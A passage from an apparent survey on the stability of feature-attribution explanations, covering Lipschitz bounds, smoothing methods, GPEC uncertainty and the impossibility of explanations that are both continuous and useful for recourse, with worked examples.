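Limiting how fast the score can change helps some explanation methods. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, using a version of the Lipschitz condition that allows exceptions. A score is probabilistically Lipschitz if, for two random inputs at most r apart, it changes by at most L times their distance with probability at least 1 − α. They define the astuteness of an explanation method similarly, as the probability that two such inputs get explanations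 at most λ times as far apart as the inputs are.

Their theorems cover three kinds of method:

- **SHAP**, with λ = 2√d · L for d features. The probability can be lower than 1 − α, because SHAP also evaluates the model on inputs with missing features, where the score may be less smooth.
- **Methods that remove one feature at a time**, such as occlusion and CXPlain, with the same λ and a probability of at least 1 − α. Khan and colleagues state no extra assumption here, although these methods also evaluate inputs with a missing feature.
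- **RISE**, which averages the score over randomly masked inputs that retain a given feature, with λ = √d · L. This result requires the Lipschitz condition to hold without exceptions.

All three methods compute attributions from the model's scores. For example, feature removal gives feature i the attribution f(x) − f(x without i). When the input moves by a distance s, each score changes by at most Ls, so the attribution changes by at most 2Ls. Combining d features multiplies this limit by √d. SHAP averages many such differences, which can't increase the limit.

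A derivative also uses a difference in scores, but divides it by the step size, (f(x + t) − f(x))/t, and lets t shrink to zero. The same argument limits the change in this ratio to 2Ls/t, which grows without limit as t shrinks. For the function |x|, removing the feature by setting it to zero gives an attribution of |x|, which is continuous, while the gradient jumps at zero. SmoothGrad avoids this problem by averaging gradients over a neighbourhood of fixed size. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work that relates the stability of SmoothGrad and of a continuous version of LIME to the largest gradient of the score. The usual version of LIME for tabular data can sort feature values into bins, so two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get very different explanations, however smooth the model is.

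The theorems don't cover a self-explaining network's relevance scores either, because even a perfectly smooth score, such as the lender's, doesn't determine the weights.

In experiments with seven datasets, four classifiers and three explanation methods, measured astuteness was always above the predicted minimum, often by a wide margin. The guarantee is weak for images, since 2√d is about 111 for CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues also trained the same network with no, weak and strong limits on its Lipschitz constant, and astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ when the limit was stronger. Some of this gain could come from scale. Dividing every score by 10 makes all attributions 10 times smaller, and therefore closer together by the same factor, without making the explanation more consistent about which features matter.

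### A bound with a doubtful premise

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* gives a simpler guarantee. If the model's output has local Lipschitz constant L_f, and the explanation is a function of that output with Lipschitz constant L_E, then a perturbation of length at most ε changes the explanation by at most L_E · L_f · ε. The mathematics is correct, but treating the explanation as a function of the output alone implies that any two inputs with the same output have the same explanation.

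The assumption that an explanation changes by at most L_E times the change in the model's output holds in special cases. For example, the probability gradient of a sigmoid classifier, p(1 − p)w, depends on the input only through p. The assumption fails for a model that scores applicants by the higher of two exam marks. Applicants with marks of (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) get the same score, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no finite L_E satisfies the bound. Dombrowski and colleagues provide a practical counterexample with photographs they manipulated so that the explanations changed almost completely while the model's outputs barely changed.

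Two inputs with the same score can have different explanations even when the explanation varies smoothly with the input. If the score is x₁ + x₂, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a score of 1, but gradient times input gives (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second.

Elsewhere, the same paper defines the explanation as a function of the input and assumes that this function is Lipschitz. This avoids the counterexamples, but the paper then assumes that the explanation is stable rather than deriving its stability from the smoothness of the model.

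### A smoothed explanation describes a smoothed model

The expected result of SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of the average of f over noisy copies of the input. Softplus smoothing gives the exact gradient of the softplus network. Neither the averaged function nor the softplus network makes the predictions that the user sees, and both can disagree with them. In the exam example, an applicant with two marks of 0.45 falls short of the 0.5 threshold. The softplus version of the score with β = 10 is 0.519, so the explanation comes from a model that would have admitted this applicant.

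Whether this matters depends on the size of the change a reader has in mind. For an applicant with marks of 0.52 and 0.48, the gradient is (1, 0), and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives about (0.61, 0.39). Raising the second mark by 0.01 doesn't change the score, as the gradient implies. Raising it by 0.1 increases the score by 0.06, and the smoothed explanation's prediction of 0.039 is closer to this than the gradient's prediction of 0. The smoothed explanation roughly describes a neighbourhood, so it misleads a reader who takes it as a description of the point.

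In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) try to measure how much faithfulness is lost through smoothing. They treat the explanation of an image as an image itself and use a Fourier transform to split it into coarse and fine patterns. The explanation's expected frequency is the average frequency of these patterns, weighted by their power, so a grainy explanation has a high expected frequency. Their proxy for lost faithfulness, the explanation gap, is the absolute difference between the expected frequency of an explanation and that of the plain gradient, so the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

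They compared a ReLU network with a network that used softplus with β = 0.9 during training, both on Imagenette. The values are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000:

| Explanation | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
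| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

For the ReLU network, SmoothGrad reduced the expected frequency by about a quarter, but it also produced the largest gap in the comparison. The softplus network's plain gradient had no gap and was even smoother, so SmoothGrad could do little to smooth it further. SmoothGrad also made little difference on networks pretrained on ImageNet, with gaps of 0.017 for ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer.

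These results favour smoothing the model, but ReLU networks usually learned faster. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore stopped training at a fixed accuracy to keep the comparison fair.

The gap is also a weak measure of faithfulness. Shifting a map to another part of the image doesn't change its frequencies, so a map that highlights a cloud instead of a truck could have a gap of zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to position as an advantage. Expected frequency describes how much neighbouring pixels differ within one map, not how much the map changes between nearby inputs. A method that returned the same grainy picture for every input would be perfectly stable and still have a high expected frequency.

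### Warning the reader instead

Another option is to leave both the model and the explanation unchanged and tell the reader where the explanation is unreliable. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) propose a method for this, called GPEC, in *Explanation Uncertainty with Decision Boundary Awareness*. GPEC fits a Gaussian process to a set of inputs and their explanations. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts values at new inputs and attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance is high when a new input is unlike the inputs with known explanations, and a function called the kernel determines how alike two inputs are.

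Most kernels use the straight-line distance between inputs. GPEC instead compares the parts of the decision boundary close to each input:

k(x, y) = ∬ exp(−λ d(m, m′)) q(m | x) q(m′ | y) dm dm′.

Here m and m′ are points on the boundary, and d(m, m′) is the length of the shortest path along the boundary between them. The weight q(m | x) is proportional to exp(−ρ‖x − m‖²) times the density of boundary points, so points near x get more weight. When ρ is very large, only the boundary point nearest x affects the result.

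Suppose a strip of class B, 0.02 wide and 1 unit long, extends into the region of class A. Two inputs lie opposite each other halfway along the strip, each 0.01 outside it. They are 0.04 apart, but the path along the boundary between the boundary points nearest to them runs around the tip of the strip and is 1.02 long. With λ = 1 and a very large ρ, their similarity is e^(−1.02), or 0.36. If we know the explanation of one input exactly, the variance for the other is 1 − 0.36², or 87% of its maximum. Two inputs equally far apart alongside a straight boundary have a similarity of 0.96 and a variance of 8%.

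Hill and colleagues show that similarity falls as the boundary becomes more complex. In their experiments, uncertainty was high near winding parts of the boundary, and average uncertainty fell when they regularised the classifiers more strongly. GPEC can also include the sampling error of methods such as SHAP. Its main practical difficulty is finding points on the boundary and estimating the paths between them, which is hard with many features.

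The kernel can also miss instability, because it depends only on the boundary. In the exam example, admitted applicants with marks of (0.52, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.52) have opposite gradients, but their nearest boundary point is the same corner, (0.5, 0.5). With a very large ρ, the kernel treats them as identical. It does better for rejected applicants with marks of (0.48, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.48), whose nearest boundary points lie on different sides of the corner. The path along the boundary between those points is 0.06 long, about four times the distance between the applicants.

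## Explanations that cannot be both useful for changing a decision and continuous

Someone who was denied a loan may care less about why the model rejected them than about what to change before applying again. Recourse is a feasible change that gets them the decision they want. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some models, no attribution method can point everyone towards recourse and also change continuously with the input. Smoothing the attributions can't solve this, because the result also covers smoothed methods.

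### Recourse sensitivity and the theorem

The definition assumes that a person can move from their current input x to any input y at most a distance δ away (their reach), unless a constraint rules it out, such as the fact that nobody can lower their age. A utility function u(x, y) measures how much the move is worth to them, and they are satisfied if u(x, y) is at least τ. Someone who wants a higher credit score f might have u(x, y) = f(y) − f(x), so that τ is the gain they need.

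Let T(x) be the set of inputs that are within reach and satisfactory. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, wherever T(x) is not empty,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x).

If we read the attribution as an arrow starting at x, it must point towards at least one satisfactory input. Its length doesn't matter, and it can point anywhere if the person has no recourse.

The continuity requirement is also lenient. Fokkema and colleagues allow φ to be arbitrarily steep as long as it is continuous, so the theorem also rules out combining recourse sensitivity with the stricter Lipschitz condition. Each requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a constant attribution is continuous, and a counterfactual explanation, which names the nearest input with the desired outcome, is always recourse sensitive if φ(x) is the difference between that input and x.

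The theorem holds for any δ > 0 and any τ, under these conditions:

- The utility depends on x and y only through the model's outputs f(x) and f(y).
- There are two outputs z₁ and z₂ such that going from z₁ to z₂ satisfies the person but staying at z₁ does not.
- The input space contains a straight segment longer than δ, along which people can move freely.
- There are either no further constraints, a limit on how many features a person can change, or a limit on the directions in which they can move.

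Then there is a continuous model f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

This result concerns different inputs to one fixed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a separate result about different trained models. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all of them can both reflect the individual model and stay the same after retraining with another random seed.

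### The proof for a quadratic score

One example is f(x) = x² with one feature, a reach of 2 and a required gain of 1. Moving left by 2 changes the score by (x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x, which is at least 1 if x ≤ 0.75. Moving right by 2 changes it by 4 + 4x, which is at least 1 if x ≥ −0.75. Because x² curves upwards, if the full move in one direction fails, any shorter move in that direction also fails.

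| Position | Moving left | Moving right | Attribution must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −0.75 | Works | Fails | Negative |
| −0.75 ≤ x ≤ 0.75 | Works | Works | Negative or positive |
| x > 0.75 | Fails | Works | Positive |

A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. A person at that point who follows the attribution stays put and gains nothing, even though moving in either direction could gain enough. So no continuous attribution works for everyone.

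The general proof replaces x² with a function that works for any utility. When people have a reach of 2, this function equals z₁ between −1.5 and 1.5, rises to z₂ at −1.75 and 1.75, and stays at z₂ beyond those points. Someone at −1 can reach z₂ only by moving left, someone at 1 only by moving right, and someone at 0 by moving either way. In higher dimensions, the same function varies along the segment in the third condition.

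The gradient of x² is 2x, which fails only at x = 0. SmoothGrad, which is always continuous, also gives 2x on average and fails at the same point. Readers can also be misled near that point, because they would consider the gradient's size, which the definition ignores. At x = 0.001 the gradient is 0.002, which suggests that the feature hardly matters, even though a move of 1 in the right direction would be enough to change the decision.

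Suppose people overlook any attribution smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. If φ has a Lipschitz constant of K, its magnitude is below 0.5 within 0.5/K of its zero. For the gradient, K = 2, so everyone within 0.25 of the zero gets an attribution that people overlook. Raising K to 200 reduces that distance to 0.0025, but the attribution can then go from −0.5 to 0.5 over 0.005, which is practically a jump.

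The conflict also depends on how far a person can move. If that distance is 0.5 instead of 2, moving left gives recourse only up to x = −0.75, and moving right only from x = 0.75. Nobody in between has recourse, so the attribution can pass through zero there and still point everyone who has recourse in a direction that works.

Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with an added quadratic feature. One of their examples comes from a website that kept rejecting a co-author's photograph for a Dutch railway card. They imagine a check that squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the picture if the result is large enough. If the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero, although making the background either lighter or darker would help.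 For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel zero, one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value, and SHAP gave a barely noticeable negative one. A user could not tell from any of these maps that the picture needed more contrast.

Some methods fail over a much wider range. Suppose someone with a reach of 2 wants to halve the score f(x) = exp(−x²). At x = 3, they can do this only by moving right. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives f(x) − 1, which is negative and so points left, towards higher scores. This is reasonable as an attribution, since a value of 3 instead of 0 did lower the score, but it is bad advice for someone who wants to lower the score further.

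### A jump far from the boundary

In the disc example, a model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and accepts everyone else, with f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1. The shortest way out from x is

φ(x) = x/‖x‖ − x.

The shortest change φ recommends is (0.999, 0) for a person at (0.001, 0) and (−0.999, 0) for a person at (−0.001, 0), so two almost identical people are advised to move in opposite directions. At the centre, the shortest change has the same length in every direction, and no choice among them makes φ continuous there.

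Boundary-based explanations of a circular classifier were also least stable at the center of the disc, for the same reason. The boundary surrounds the person and every part of it is equally near, so a small change in the person's features can change which part is nearest and make the explanation jump. The center is the point in the disc farthest from the boundary, so a change in the predicted class doesn't cause this jump.

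A longer route out might avoid the jump. Fokkema and colleagues show that this depends on reach:

- If δ is less than 1, people near the centre can't get out, so the arrows can shrink to zero there.
- If δ is more than 2, everyone can get out in any direction, so all the arrows can point the same way.
- If δ is at least 1 but less than 2, no continuous attribution works.

To see why the last case fails, take δ = 1.5. Someone 0.9 from the centre can't get out by moving through the centre, because the far side is 1.9 away. So no useful arrow on the circle of radius 0.9 points directly at the centre. By the Poincaré–Bohl theorem, a continuous field of arrows with this property must be zero somewhere inside that circle. A zero arrow gives no direction for getting out, even though everyone inside the circle has one.

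### When both properties are possible

An explanation can be both recourse sensitive and continuous if the region of satisfactory inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for a person who wants a particular class and faces no constraints. Every input x then has exactly one nearest point P(x) in the region, and the explanation φ(x) = P(x) − x has both properties. It never changes by more than the input does, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

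A linear classifier meets this condition, and so does the disc if the model accepts people inside it instead of outside. In the exam example, the accepted region is convex if the university requires at least 0.5 on both exams. An applicant with marks of (0.31, 0.30) should then raise them by (0.19, 0.20), and one with marks of (0.30, 0.31) should raise them by (0.20, 0.19), which is nearly the same advice. If the university requires at least 0.5 on either exam, the region is not convex, and the smallest sufficient change is (0.19, 0) for the first applicant but (0, 0.19) for the second.

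Convexity is sufficient for explanations to be both useful and continuous, but it isn't necessary. Under the second rule, the university could tell all rejected applicants to raise both marks equally. This advice changes continuously and works for anyone who can raise both marks enough, but it requires twice as many extra marks as they need to be accepted.

The jumps are rare, so another option is to tolerate them. For the nearest-point method, they occur only at inputs with more than one nearest satisfactory point, and the set of such inputs has zero volume. Fokkema and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because around every jump there are people with nearly identical inputs who get very different advice.

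### Abstract features and lists of options

Restricting models to those with convex target regions would exclude most useful classifiers, so Fokkema and colleagues also suggest changing the form of the explanation, first by using more abstract features in which the model is linear. The disc model makes the same decisions with the score x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is linear in the two squares. "Increase the sum of the squares" is correct advice everywhere inside the disc, including at the centre. However, the person must still decide how to change x₁ and x₂, and the original explanation jumped because it made that choice for them.

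The second suggestion is to return a set of options instead of one. In the quadratic example, people between −0.75 and 0.75 would learn that they can move either way. This doesn't completely restore continuity. At x = −1 the set can contain only moves to the left, and at x = 1 only moves to the right. A left move can't gradually become a right move without passing through zero, so somewhere an option must appear or vanish abruptly. But two neighbours can now always have an option in common, which seems to be most of what people want from stability.

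The method in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) lists every counterfactual that is at most ε farther away than the nearest one. If a person's input changes by less than ε/2 and their class stays the same, their old nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to stay on the list. A change of size s can increase the distance to that counterfactual by at most s and reduce the shortest distance to any counterfactual by at most s, so the gap between the two distances is at most 2s, which is less than ε. Counterfactuals near the cut-off can still drop off the list after a tiny change.

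With continuous features, the full list is usually infinite. Leofante and Potyka therefore select at most five sufficiently different options, which loses the guarantee. They compared this method with DiCE, a standard way to generate diverse counterfactuals, by adding small random changes to inputs and measuring how far the lists moved. The average distance was 0.21 for their method and 0.33 for DiCE on a diabetes dataset, and 0.88 and 1.73 on a dataset of online news articles. Shorter lists of varied options seem to help in practice, though random changes don't test the worst case.

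*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also defines an explainer as returning a set, and proves that several combinations of plausible requirements cannot be satisfied even under this definition.

### Relevance scores as advice

When h(x) = x, the smoothness condition P3 makes a self-explaining network's relevance scores continuous, so the theorem applies to them. In the earlier model of x² with θ(x) = x, the weights satisfy P3 with L = 1, but someone at x = 0 sees a weight of zero and has no reason to think that changing this feature would help. Choosing a different continuous θ would only move this failure to another value of x.

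More accurate slopes don't help either, because the true slope of x² at zero is zero. Recourse can require a large step, and a slope describes only very small ones. Displaying the products θᵢhᵢ is worse in this example, because at x = −1 the product is 1, which points right, but this person can gain only by moving left.

Concepts can partly resolve this conflict. A network for the disc with the concepts x₁² and x₂² could give both a weight of 1, so that everyone inside the disc gets the same advice, which is to raise either concept. This advice is stable, but it is useful only if the person understands the concepts and knows how to change them. That is plausible for concepts a designer has chosen and named, but much less so for concepts a network has learned from pixels.

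### Are stability and recourse separate aims?

A natural reply to the theorem is that nobody should expect one explanation to be both continuous and useful for changing a decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) supports this well. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. The requirement is meant to expose discrimination, let people correct wrong data, and help them do better next time. Many lenders list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. For one applicant in a credit dataset, each of the top four SHAP features either couldn't be changed or wouldn't have altered the decision. Changing monthly income or the number of credit lines would have worked, but neither was among the four.

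Cheon and colleagues give each feature a responsiveness score, which is the share of feasible changes to that feature alone that produce the desired decision. In one example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Two of the three possible reductions in loans lead to approval, so loans score 2/3. The guarantor feature scores 1 because adding a guarantor always leads to approval, and age scores 0 because it can't be changed.

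This score can avoid the conflict because it doesn't contain a direction. In the quadratic example, if all moves within reach are equally likely, the score is 0.5 at x = 0 and almost the same on either side. Everyone near zero can correctly conclude from it that changing the feature can help, but they still have to find out which way to move.

The two aims aren't fully independent, though. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old whom a bank advises to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving the money takes her two years, so the advice is useful only if it still holds when she is 34. They prove that a counterfactual is uninformative about the model if it holds neither in a region around the suggested input nor, as a suggested change, in a region around the person's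 current input. They therefore propose that providers state these regions. The advice on one of their example cards is to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks, which the card says works only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

This kind of stability is compatible with the theorem, because advice can also be valid for people who were given different advice. In the quadratic example, a provider could tell everyone below zero to move left by 2 and everyone else to move right by 2. The advice jumps at zero, but "move right by 2" is valid from −0.75 upwards, so anyone at or above zero can drift left by 0.75 and the advice will still work. For someone acting on an explanation, this margin matters more than whether a near neighbour received the same explanation.

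Fokkema and colleagues conclude that when an explanation is meant to provide recourse, recourse should take priority over robustness. That seems right for an individual who has asked for advice. However, in a later paper, *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) find that recourse can be harmful at the system level and is "not reliably beneficial", so providers should not necessarily offer it as widely as possible.

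Separating the aims weakens part of the case for smoothness in self-explaining networks. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted stable weights partly because people use them to predict what would happen if their circumstances changed. Smooth weights can support such predictions for small changes, but an applicant who needs a large change should get the result of a separate search for recourse, along with the range in which that result holds.
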